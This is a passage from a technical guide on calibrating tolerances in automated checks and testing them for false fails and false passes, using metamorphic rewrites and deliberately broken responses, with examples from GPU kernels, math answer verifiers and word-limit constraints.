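The parameter σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes 1 − e^(−z/σ), which gives an exponential tail. When ξ is clearly positive, the tail is heavy and a high percentile can be too extreme to use as a bound.

In one project, a test required the distance between two distributions to stay below 0.1, and it failed 17 times in 500 runs. The largest distance Dutta and colleagues saw was about 0.15, but using that as the bound would not have shown how often later runs would exceed it. They fitted the tail of the observed distances instead and estimated the 99.9th percentile at 0.2. A million further runs were consistent with this estimate, and the developers adopted it as the new bound.

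FLEX proposed a fix for 28 of 35 such tests. It estimated a bound from the fitted tail in 17 and by resampling the observed extremes in 2, and in the remaining 9 it only recommended rerunning the test after a failure. The other 7 tests already had looser bounds than the ones FLEX calculated. Developers accepted 9 of the 19 fixes sent to them and rejected 6.

Two of the rejections point to the method's main weakness, its assumption that the code is correct. In one project with a tolerance of 0.00001, FLEX estimated that the test needed a bound of 3.27, more than 300,000 times as large. The developers investigated and found a real bug. A bound fitted only to correct results limits false fails but does not measure the risk of false passes. Fitting a compliance check's tolerance to the word counts of whatever a model writes would be worse, because the tolerance would expand to cover the model's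 violations.

### Weighing false fails against missed faults

Xia, Dutta and colleagues, in *FASER*, add the missing half by planting faults. Their tool, FASER, runs the original test 100 times and makes a conservative estimate of how often it would pass at each possible bound. It then makes small changes to the code, such as turning a minus into a plus or replacing a library function with a similar one. It discards changes that crash the test or leave the distribution of results much the same, and runs each of the others 100 times. The average share of those runs that fail at a given bound measures how well the test catches faults. FASER looks for the bound that maximises

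w × P(correct code passes) + (1 − w) × P(planted fault fails)

on the condition that correct code passes more than 99% of the time. The weight w sets how much a false fail matters compared with a missed fault.

One of the tests checks an attack on a classifier by requiring its accuracy under attack to fall below 0.5. In 100 correct runs the accuracy never exceeded 0.24. FASER lowered the bound to 0.29, which raised the share of faulty runs caught from 77% to 88%. A bound of 0.18 would have caught 95%, but correct code would have passed only 84% of the time.

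FASER found 23 of 87 tests too loose, meaning that a tighter bound would catch at least 5 percentage points more of the planted faults. Tightening the bounds raised the average catch rate in those 23 tests from 36% to 52%. Almost half the faulty runs still passed, so a better tolerance does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing or too little. The share of loose tests may be lower in practice, because Xia and colleagues left out every test that had failed at its original bound, and those tests are the most likely to be tight.

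Developers accepted 14 of the 19 changes sent to them and rejected none. One of the new bounds later began to fail because the developers made a code change that shifted its results, and they had to set it again.

### Learned and derived bounds for GPU kernels

GPU kernels show when a tolerance learned from past results stops working. Computers round the results of most operations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A correct kernel's output may therefore differ from the reference output, and a check that required exact equality would reject it.

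A tolerance that is too strict has a similar effect. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001. Operations that add up about a million numbers have an inherent error close to 0.0001, so the stricter setting removes correct kernels for those operations from the results. The remaining kernels look faster on average, even though none of them has changed. The same could happen in an evaluation that averages quality over compliant responses only, because the strictness of the check determines which responses are included.

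Most existing tolerances, however, are too loose. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that they are one to three orders of magnitude above the kernels' observed error. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) calculated tolerances from measured errors instead. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, took the 95th percentile of those errors and multiplied it by 1.5. The resulting tolerances were up to 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked ones. They raised the share of faulty runs caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but wrongly failed 20 of 1,882 correct runs. Sarkar held back no runs for validation and used one model of GPU, so the experiment could not show whether the tolerances would work on new runs or other GPUs.

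Shi applied the same rule to kernels from three other libraries, setting the tolerances on earlier runs and testing them on later ones. These tolerances failed between 31% and 41% of correct runs, and at least 90% when the inputs included rows of numbers that make the operation unusually sensitive to rounding. By contrast, the counts of false fails barely changed when Shi repeated the main comparison of fixed tolerances on an older generation of GPU.

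A single tolerance works poorly across different inputs because the size of the legitimate error depends on the input. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the total is small but the rounding errors of the large numbers remain. For one kernel, Shi found that correct implementations needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 20 times that, 0.125, on difficult ones. A check with a tolerance wide enough for the difficult inputs will miss many faults on the ordinary ones.

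Shi's alternative, called numoracle, derives a separate bound for every number in the output. The tester writes the operation as a reference program and marks where a correct kernel may round and in what format. The tool runs that program at high precision and carries an error bound along with each value:

- Rounding a value v adds an error of at most about u|v|, where u is the precision of the format.
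- Later operations enlarge or shrink that error by known amounts. Doubling a value, for example, doubles its error.
- In a sum of n terms, the accumulated rounding error can reach about n × u times the total size of the terms if all the errors point the same way. If they are random and average zero, √n × u times that size is a more realistic scale, which for 10,000 terms is 100 times smaller.

By default the tool uses the smaller estimate, but it has to track errors that share a source. In one of Shi's examples, a program rounds a number once, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the results. The same rounding error enters the sum 4,096 times, for a total error of 8. A tolerance calculated as if the errors were independent would be only 1.42, and every correct kernel would fail.

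Numoracle produced no false fails in 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants on each of two GPUs. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Shi gave learned tolerances a generous trial by tuning 400 versions. On one library, any version that kept false fails to 1% on every type of input caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. On unfamiliar inputs, numoracle could not establish a finite bound for 536 of 14,400 correct runs, so it returned no verdict, which is better than failing them.

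The reference can also be wrong. In one case the exact value was about 0.0014649 and the kernel returned almost exactly that, but the reference, computed at lower precision, gave 0.0018158. PyTorch's standard comparison failed the correct kernel because the reference was 24% off. Computing the reference at higher precision removes this error, which a looser tolerance would have hidden.

A tolerance also has to reflect what an error does when the kernel is used, and the size of the error is an unreliable guide to that. Wang and colleagues took 1,160 kernels that passed KernelBench's tolerances and substituted them into 13 working models. At least one of the model's answers changed in 55% of 2,739 trials, although its accuracy usually moved by no more than half a percentage point. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points in 11 trials, and in the worst of them one model dropped from 67.0% to 5.5%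 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Errors of equal size changed 73.6% of a model's answers when applied to one operation and none when applied to another.

### Choosing the tolerance by cost

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) sets each threshold between the largest error of correct kernels and the smallest error of faulty ones, ideally with a wide gap on both sides. If compliant and non-compliant responses separate that cleanly, any tolerance in the gap will do. Usually they overlap, and the builder has to trade one error against the other. On a set of responses that people have labelled, the best tolerance is the one that minimises

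cost(false fail) × false fails + cost(false pass) × false passes

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 emails written under a limit of 200 words. People have counted the words in the body of each email and found that 800 comply. The automatic counter sometimes includes the subject line or splits a hyphenated word, so it tends to overcount slightly. With no tolerance, it fails 40 of the compliant emails. The table gives the results for four tolerances, and all the figures are invented.

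| Tolerance | Highest count that passes | False fails | False passes | Observed pass rate | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false pass costs 10 | Cost if a false fail costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 40 | 0 | 76.0% | 40 | **40** | 400 |
| 2% | 204 | 12 | 4 | 79.2% | **16** | 52 | 124 |
| 5% | 210 | 5 | 15 | 81.0% | 20 | 155 | 65 |
| 10% | 220 | 2 | 40 | 83.8% | 42 | 402 | **60** |

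If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the best tolerance is 2%. If a false pass is ten times as bad, perhaps because the email goes into a form that cuts off everything after 200 words, the best tolerance is 0%. If a false fail is ten times as bad, perhaps because someone has to rewrite every rejected email and a few extra words do no harm, the best tolerance is 10%.

A rough estimate of how much worse one error is than the other is often enough to choose a tolerance. In this example, 2% remains the best of the four tolerances unless a false pass is more than seven times as bad as a false fail, or a false fail is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false pass. The 10% tolerance is best only if a false fail is more than eight times as bad as a false pass.

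The share of compliant responses in the sample affects the answer too. In terms of the error rates, the cost per response at tolerance t is

cost(false fail) × π × β(t) + cost(false pass) × (1 − π) × α(t)

where π is the true compliance rate, and β(t) and α(t) are the false-fail and false-pass rates at that tolerance. FASER's formula is the same trade-off without π. At equal costs, the example favours 2% over 0% only while more than about 36% of responses comply. Below that rate there are so many violations that the extra false passes outweigh the false fails avoided. A tolerance chosen on a strong model's responses may therefore be too lenient for a weak model. An evaluation that compares the two still needs one tolerance for both, so the sample should include responses from each.

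Small counts make the choice less certain than the table suggests. Four false passes among 200 violations give a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5%. Choosing the tolerance and measuring its errors on the same responses also makes the error rates look lower than they are. For each kernel, Shi picked the tolerance that caught the most faults without failing any correct run in the main trials. These tolerances caught 52 of 53 faults, slightly more than numoracle, but failed 70% of correct runs on the difficult inputs. An evaluator should choose the tolerance on one part of the labelled set and report its error rates on the rest.

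### A stated limit and a rounding error

The comparison with software testing is weaker when a constraint has a literal meaning. A kernel is still correct if its output differs from the reference in the last digit because of rounding, but a 204-word email has broken a 200-word limit. A tolerance on a word limit can serve two purposes, which the builder should keep separate.

The first is to allow for mistakes by the counter, as in the worked example, where only the measurement is in doubt. It is better to fix the counter and then see how much tolerance is still needed. Where the constraint itself doesn't say how to count, a builder can borrow the idea of a derived bound. If nobody has specified whether "follow-up" is one word or two, the check can count the email both ways and pass it if either count is within the limit. An email without hyphens then gets no margin, while a flat 2% tolerance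 would have given it four words.

The second purpose of a tolerance is to forgive small violations because users would not mind them. A tolerance used this way changes the constraint, so it belongs in the constraint's written entry and in the published result. "At most 200 words, with up to 204 accepted" is a reasonable standard, but a compliance rate measured against it is not the rate for "at most 200 words".

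Some constraints should have no tolerance of either kind. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a verifier that gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases, so 12 of 13 circuit designs were enough. One submission passed even though the verifier had proved that one of its circuits was wrong. A percentage suits measurements that vary slightly, but a single failure is enough to violate a requirement that must always hold. For example, an agent required to keep a password secret has failed if it reveals the password in one conversation out of 13.

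Models also change more abruptly than most software. The false-pass count in the worked example depends on how many emails fall just over the limit, which in turn depends on the model that wrote them. If a new version's emails clustered within two or three words of the 200-word limit, many more would fall between 201 and 204 words, and a 2% tolerance would pass most of them. The bound that FASER set failed for a comparable reason, and developers later had to reset it. The labelled set needs fresh responses whenever the model changes, with extra ones close to the limit, because the tolerance can change only those verdicts. The cost calculation then has to weight any extra borderline cases back to their normal share.

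### Testing whether the threshold can be met

A tolerance can also be so tight that nobody who follows the instructions can meet it. The usual calibration, which runs a reference solution through the verifier, can miss this because that solution may use a different method from the one the instructions prescribe, or make the same assumptions as the verifier.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* introduces a test for this problem, the *achievability probe*. The team asked coding agents to repair old scientific software and to rebuild engineering programs, such as circuit simulators, from written specifications. For the probe, the team solved every case by the method in the specification and compared the resulting error with the tolerance. The first use of the probe exposed four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. An agent that followed the specification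 exactly would have failed those cases, and its failure would have been recorded as a lack of ability. The team deleted one case because it could not show that any threshold for it was reachable.

These were among the study's 28 verifier defects. Another sign of such defects was agreement between solutions that different models had produced separately. In one task, three models gave identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor missing from the specification. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four solutions agreed with each other and the reference was right.

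Probing a word limit means asking a capable writer to write the email with everything the prompt requires, then counting the words. If the shortest acceptable version has 230 words, the limit conflicts with the rest of the prompt. A 10% tolerance would still fail that version. A 15% tolerance would pass it, but would also pass 230-word emails that are too long because of padding. The builder should raise the limit or ask for less content.

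## Testing for false fails with rewrites that should not matter

To measure a check's errors directly, people have to read and label a large set of responses. Metamorphic testing needs much less reading because it compares the check's verdicts on related responses. Suppose an email meets its constraint, and the builder adds a line break at the end. The constraint allows this, so the new version must comply too. If the check passes the original but fails the new version, the second verdict is a false fail, found without anyone labeling the new version.

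In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method for programs whose answers are hard to verify. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network where every link runs both ways. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the program's route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. If the distances differ, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they match, since a program that always returned zero would pass this test.

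A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*, a known relation between the right results for two related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides metamorphic testing into four steps: the tester chooses an input, transforms it into a second one, runs the system on both, and checks whether the results satisfy the relation. The method is attractive mostly because it saves labour. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them.

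### Testing the model or testing the check

Most work on language models uses the method to test the model. The tester rewrites the prompt, collects a new response and expects the same behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

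To test a check, the builder rewrites the response without changing the prompt or rerunning the model. If the rewrite preserves compliance, the verdict should stay the same, and any change comes from the check.

*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) applies this idea to CodeQL, a tool that scans programs for security flaws. It rewrites a function so that the flaw remains and looks for cases where the alert disappears. Such a case reveals an existing gap in the tool, which would also have missed the flaw if a programmer had written the function that way from the start. Similarly, a compliant response that fails only after someone puts a phrase in italics reveals an existing error in the verifier, and some model will eventually write the phrase in italics unprompted.

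The paper limits its rewrites to changes that could plausibly occur in routine maintenance, because scrambled code would defeat the tool but reveal little about how it performs in everyday use. For a compliance check, plausible rewrites are those that models produce, such as headings, bold type and stray line breaks. Replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet would break many string matches, but few models write that way.

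The starting response should be known to comply. Otherwise, a changed verdict shows that the check made a mistake, but not which verdict was wrong. The check may have passed a non-compliant email by accident and then correctly failed the rewritten version.

### An audit of four mathematics verifiers

Xin (2026) ran the most detailed test of this kind in *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference answer. Hugging Face, which publishes widely used AI software, had reported that one such tool accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed the difficulty of reading LaTeX, the notation for typesetting formulas. Xin wanted to know which forms of answer caused the rejections and whether other tools had the same problem.

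The audit covered four verifiers. Two were configurations of Hugging Face's math-verify library, one that looks for LaTeX (the default) and one that looks for plain expressions. The third, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies both answers and compares the text. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and finally computer algebra.

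Xin started from 4,990 reference answers and applied 43 transformations, which produced 307,420 verdicts. The transformations fall into three classes:

- *Equivalent:* the new answer is mathematically identical, and the verifier is meant to handle its form. A rejection is a false fail.
- *Dependent on the verifier's purpose:* the new answer has a box around it, a unit after it or "The answer is" in front. Xin reports these results but does not count them as errors.
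- *Changed in meaning:* the new answer is wrong, for example because it is off by one. An acceptance is a false pass.

Xin also scored each verifier only on the forms it is meant to handle. The string normaliser accepted no boxed answers and the LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1%, but the normaliser isn't meant to find answers inside boxes. Deciding which forms a verifier should handle is a judgement, so Xin published the assignments for others to dispute.

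Crashes and timeouts counted as no verdict. If they had counted as rejections, a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would have appeared to have a false-pass rate of zero.

| Verifier | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Share of its failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% | 17.5% |
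| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% | 93.0% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% | 74.1% |

The cascade failed only on equivalent answers it could not parse, and it judged all the others correctly. Its builder should therefore fix the parser and leave the comparison unchanged. A benchmark that counts a missing verdict as a fail would hide the source of these errors, because the model loses the point whether the parser or the comparison is at fault.

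The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent pairs. Some of that disagreement is by design, because the plain-expression configuration is not meant to handle 8,313 of the pairs. On the remaining 22,953, they disagreed on about 36%, calculated from Xin's counts. That is still enough for a change in one setting to alter a benchmark score substantially, and papers seldom report the setting.

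Whitespace and punctuation caused about 68% of the failures across the four verifiers, counting cases with no verdict as failures. For example, both configurations accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A builder who trusted the earlier explanation might have spent weeks improving the LaTeX parser, when removing a trailing full stop would have prevented more false fails.

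The size of that share partly reflects the choice of tests. Whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up about 55% of the tests on equivalent answers. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these rewrites and 37.5% of the rewrites of sets, so it was about equally unreliable on both. Whitespace caused far more of its failures than sets did because there were 15,704 whitespace tests and only 634 tests with sets.

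The mix of tests and the choice of starting answers can also change how the verifiers rank. Without the whitespace and punctuation tests, the LaTeX configuration fails about 3% of equivalent answers and the string normaliser about 5%, which reverses their order. Xin wrote 2,000 of the 4,990 starting answers artificially, because sets and intervals are rare in existing datasets. On the other 2,990, the cascade accepted 88.3% and the string normaliser 87.8%, so the top two change places.

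Thousands of tests may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The plain-expression configuration rejected exactly half of the whitespace rewrites, 7,852 of 15,704. That would happen if half the kinds of whitespace rewrite always failed and the other half never did. In that case, adding more reference answers would narrow the confidence interval without revealing anything new about the verifier.

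The off-by-one answers produced false passes in an equally regular pattern. Three of the verifiers rejected all of these answers. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference value was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it, because its tolerance is relative and the error it allows grows with the reference value. Its overall false-pass rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the mix of small and large answers in the test. The rate would be 0% if every reference value were below 10,000 and 100% if none were.

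None of these rates is the false-fail rate β that an evaluator would see on real responses, because models do not produce the rewritten forms equally often. To estimate β, the builder can take a sample of compliant responses, sort them by form and calculate

β ≈ f₁β₁ + f₂β₂ + … + fₖβₖ

fᵢ is the share of compliant responses with form i, and βᵢ is the check's false-fail rate on that form. If 10% of a model's correct answers had stray whitespace or punctuation, a failure rate of 37.2% on those answers would add 3.7 percentage points to β. If half of them did, it would add 18.6 points. Xin did not estimate the effect on any model's score. All four verifiers are open-source, so commercial ones may behave differently.

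### Running the test on a compliance check

The same approach works for word limits, formats and other constraints on text. It takes five steps:

1. *Collect responses that certainly comply.* A person should read each one, and the set should include different lengths and layouts.
2. *List the rewrites.* The "may vary" line of the constraint's written entry supplies rewrites that must preserve a pass. The "must hold" line supplies rewrites that must turn a pass into a fail.
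3. *Certify each rewrite.* Someone has to confirm that it does what the list says for this constraint and this use of the response.
4. *Run the check* on the originals and the rewrites, and record pass, fail or no verdict for each.
5. *Break down the failures by type of rewrite,* and count how often each type occurs in real responses.

The second step needs both rewrites that should leave the verdict unchanged and rewrites that should change it, because a check that passed everything would satisfy every test of the first kind. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) pairs its tests in the same way for simulators that language models write. One kind of test changes an input for a visit that never took place, which must change nothing in the simulation. The other changes an input that a real case uses, which must change that case's results but nothing before the simulator first uses the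 input. A test that cannot run counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, includes an instruction to finish the response with an exact phrase and no other words after it. Suppose the response is an email that a person will read, and the phrase is "P.S. I do like the cake". The starting email ends with the phrase on its own line. The strict check in the table tests whether the raw text ends with exactly those characters, and the loose check applies the same test to IFEval's eight versions of the response.

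| Rewrite | Right verdict | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword an earlier sentence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Add a line break at the end | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Put "I do like the cake" in bold, with asterisks | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Put "I do like the cake" in italics, with underscores | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Change "like" to "love" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Add "Hope it helps." on the same line | Fail | Fail | Fail |
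| Add "Hope it helps." on a new line | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. The strict check has three false fails, and the loose check has one false fail and one false pass. The breakdown by type shows how to fix these errors. A check that removes whitespace from the end of the response, strips the marks for bold and italics, and then tests the ending gets all seven right. It never deletes a line, so it still detects the added "Hope it helps."

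Some rewrites have no right verdict yet. If the model adds a full stop after "cake", no other word follows the phrase, but the text no longer ends with exactly that phrase. If it writes the phrase in capitals, readers may disagree about whether it is still exact. The builder should decide such cases in the constraint's written entry. Until then, they belong in a separate group, like the boxed answers in Xin's audit, and should not count as errors.

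A rewrite that is harmless for one constraint can break another, so the builder has to check it against each constraint separately. For example, adding "Hope it helps." to the end of a response preserves compliance with a minimum word count but violates a rule that the response must end with a specific phrase. If a prompt has several constraints, the builder has to confirm that the rewrite preserves compliance with all of them before expecting the whole prompt to pass.

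The whole list should be run again after each repair, because a change that stops one false fail can introduce a false pass elsewhere. The second kind of rewrite is meant to catch those false passes.

### When the relation is wrong

The method's weak point is the third step. If a supposedly harmless rewrite makes a response break its constraint, a correct fail looks like an error. The builder may then loosen the check so much that it passes real violations.

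In mathematics, a relation can be exact. In Terragni's example, changing a number's sign must not change its square. Relations about language depend more on context. Zheng and colleagues suggest that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change a sentiment label. That holds if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but if the system gives a score, "excellent" should arguably score higher. Cho and colleagues raise the same concern about replacing "great" with "superb".

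An answer can be mathematically equivalent to the correct one and still not comply with the question. Xin treats an unreduced fraction such as 12/36 as equivalent to 1/3, which is right when only the value matters. If the question asks for a fraction in its lowest terms, the verifier should reject 12/36.

Cho and colleagues measured how often such problems occur in language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks and implemented 36 of them. They then ran about 560,000 tests on three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2), using tasks such as answering questions and classifying sentiment. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation.

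The research team then read more than 900 of these violations and judged 62% to be real faults and the other 38% or so to be false alarms. The team sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is an average over the combinations, and the share among all violations could be higher or lower.

Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. One rewrite, meant to add a small spelling mistake, turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question about Chile hard to understand. Other false alarms were false fails by the study's own program for comparing the two answers, which sometimes treated "unknown" and a longer phrase with the same meaning as different answers.

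Cho and colleagues reply that false alarms are a long-standing problem in testing language software, and that their own rate is comparable to earlier ones. Terragni, a co-author, likewise says that language models do not make the problem worse. The evidence for this is mixed. The study lists 15 earlier results, with false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%. The new rate of 38% is within that range, but it exceeds the highest figure reported in 11 of the 15. The earlier studies also tested different tasks, about half of them translation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the models.

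For someone auditing a check, the false-alarm rate matters more than how it compares with earlier work. If 38 of every 100 apparent false fails were false alarms, the audit would overstate the number of false fails by about 60%. Exact edits, such as adding a line break, should produce far fewer false alarms than the language-model paraphrases that Cho and colleagues used for their more complex relations.

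Repeating the tests does not filter out false alarms caused by bad rewrites. When Cho and colleagues ran each violating test ten times, 46% of these false alarms recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. A misspelling that ruins a question is still there on every run. Someone has to read the rewrites, and can start with a few of each type that produces failures.

For constraints that depend on meaning, a program can help check that a rewrite should not matter. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that each text implies the other, and accepts the rewrite only if both probabilities are above a threshold. For example, if a support message says "Refunds are free and take five days" and the rewrite says "Refunds take five days", the original implies the rewrite, but the rewrite does not imply that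 refunds are free. This filter makes mistakes, and it does not help with constraints on form, because a faithful paraphrase can still push an email over its word limit.

Even a correct relation misses errors that affect both results equally. Cho and colleagues checked their tests against labelled answers and found that in about 27% of tests the relation held although the original answer was wrong. A compliance check that skips the end of an email will give the same verdict before and after any change there. Rewrites that should reverse the verdict expose this kind of error, if the builder thinks of the right one.

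### Rewording the constraint

Tests on the model can produce results that look like a fault in the check. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) worded the same length constraint in several ways. They gave models 100 short tasks, each requiring a response of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three responses for every wording. A simple program counted the words. The main results cover 11 models.

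| Wording of the constraint | Responses with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

In a second round, the wording "Use no word count except N" lowered compliance from 49.2% under the plain wording to 18.7%. Of the pairs of models with different scores under both wordings, 24.1% swapped rank order. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead.

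Negative wording only partly explains the differences in compliance. In a further test with nine models, moving the number towards the end of a positive instruction lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. People also seemed to understand the instructions the same way. All five annotators agreed that both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet compliance differed by 12.2 percentage points.

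The pass rate changed because the models wrote different responses to different wordings. The word counter receives only the response and the number N, so it would return the same verdict for identical responses whatever the wording. A different rule for counting hyphenated words or headings might shift the rates, but there is little sign that it would explain the gaps. Openings such as "Here is", which add words to an otherwise correct answer, appeared in fewer than 0.4% of responses under every wording in the second round.

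A smaller test in the same study is harder to interpret. Six models had to return JSON with certain fields and no other text, and a strict parser checked the whole response. Compliance was 13.1% with the positive wording and 20.6% with the wording that used "avoid", the reverse of the pattern for word counts. In one example, GPT-4o mini put code-fence marks around valid JSON under the positive wording and left them out under the "avoid" wording. The parser rejected the first response and accepted the second, but a check that removed the marks would have accepted both. The strictness of the check may therefore account for some of the measured gap.

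An evaluator can separate the two explanations by keeping the responses and changing the check. Zhan and colleagues could rescore their stored JSON responses with the fence marks removed. If the gap between wordings disappeared, the wording would affect only how the models wrap the JSON. If the gap remained, the wording would also affect the content or structure of the JSON itself. When a judge does the scoring, the evaluator also has to keep the judge's instructions fixed, since rewording its policy can change the verdict on an identical response.

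## Testing for false passes with responses known to be wrong

A false pass raises the score and gives nobody a reason to investigate. Harmless rewrites test only for false fails, so to find false passes the builder needs *known-bad responses*, which are written to break the constraint so that any pass is an error.

### Why false passes stay hidden

Bug reports give a misleading picture of how common false passes are. In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah classified 443 reports of faulty tests from the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects. In 428 of them, the test failed although the program was correct. In the other 15, the test passed, or could have passed, when it should have failed. But the sample contains only faults that someone had noticed, reported and fixed. When developers repaired those 15 tests, two began to fail and exposed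 real bugs in the programs being tested.

Baral and Offutt point out that people have little reason to inspect a passing test, so they used programs whose faults they already knew. In one experiment, students wrote tests for a small calendar program. The tests triggered 163 failures but did not report 47 of them. Of the 163, 63 were crashes caused by missing input validation, and a crash fails a test whatever its assertions check. Without the crashes, the tests missed 47 of 100 failures. Professional engineers who tested a more complicated scheduling program missed 13 of 14, though that sample is tiny.

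Reading the check's code is not a reliable alternative. In the study by Jahangirova and colleagues, only 29% of the judgements about assertions were right. The six professional developers were right 47% of the time, and the 33 students 25%. About a fifth of all answers were "I don't know". Excluding those, 37% were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers assertions written by language models. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. An incorrect assertion was one that rejects some correct outputs, so the 49% measures how often programmers recognised assertions that cause false fails. The evidence on false passes comes from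 the programmers' ratings of how fully each assertion covered the function's behaviour. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the assertion's success at catching planted faults.

### Planting faults

*Mutation testing* replaces this kind of judgement with an experiment. The tester plants a fault in a program and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have a gap. FASER plants faults to set a numerical bound, but some checks lack a condition altogether, and changing a bound can't fix that.

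OASIs, a tool for Java programs, combines mutation testing with a search for false alarms. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *OASIs*, describe how it examines an assertion in two stages:

- *False alarms:* the tool generates inputs until it finds one on which the assertion fails although the program is right. One assertion says that x − y never equals x, and the tool refutes it by setting y to zero.
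- *Missed faults:* the tool plants faults until it finds one that changes a value the assertion could have checked, while the assertion still holds.

In their example of a missed fault, a method returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, and the assertion requires the result to be at least as large as both. The tool changes the method to return −a instead of a. With a = −1 and b = −110, the faulty method returns 1, which is larger than both numbers, so the assertion holds. Also requiring the result to equal a or b would catch the fault. A compliance check has the same weakness if it tests only that a summary is shorter than the original, because an empty summary would pass.

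Each counterexample shows that the assertion is wrong, but a person has to work out what it should require and repair it. The tool then searches for another counterexample, until it finds no more. Jahangirova and colleagues report that one to three rounds were usually enough, and that the average share of planted faults caught rose from 50% to 98%. The work also uncovered four real bugs in a widely used mathematics library. However, the lead author repaired the assertions in that study. In a later study with 29 other people, 33% of the repairs were fully correct with the tool and 21% without it.

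### Building the known-bad responses

To test a compliance check in this way, the builder damages a response instead of a program. A basic set has four kinds of known-bad response:

- *An empty response.*
- *The unchanged starting state,* such as the original draft in an editing task or the files as the agent found them.
- *A claim of success,* which says that the work is done when it isn't.
- *A correct response with one required element removed,* in a separate version for each element.

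*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) used similar sets to compare verifiers written by coding agents. One task asks for a program that finds damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files include a placeholder that returns the centre of the plate for any input. One agent's verifier checked only that the answer was a valid point on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. A better verifier simulated damage at three points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and required an answer within 3 cm of the damage.

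Claims of success are a particular risk when the check reads a conversation. In a banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity and log that it did so. Zhang and colleagues removed the logging step from a correct run. One verifier still passed the run because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. When the database can show whether a requirement is met, verifiers written with their tool, Veritas, use that result even if the conversation suggests otherwise.

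The builder also has to confirm that each damaged response is wrong. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on command-line tasks. Zhang and colleagues made 133 damaged versions of its reference solutions by cutting lines or corrupting output files, and the official tests passed 44 of them. The researchers examined these 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other 10 were false passes, so counting all 44 would have overstated the number of false passes more than fourfold.

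The set needs correct responses too, because a check that fails everything would correctly reject all the known-bad ones. Zhang and colleagues included the reference solution and, for some benchmarks, harmless variants such as a run with an extra look-up. For the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, they ran each set three times and excluded two tasks whose verdicts changed between runs.

### Deleting parts of the check

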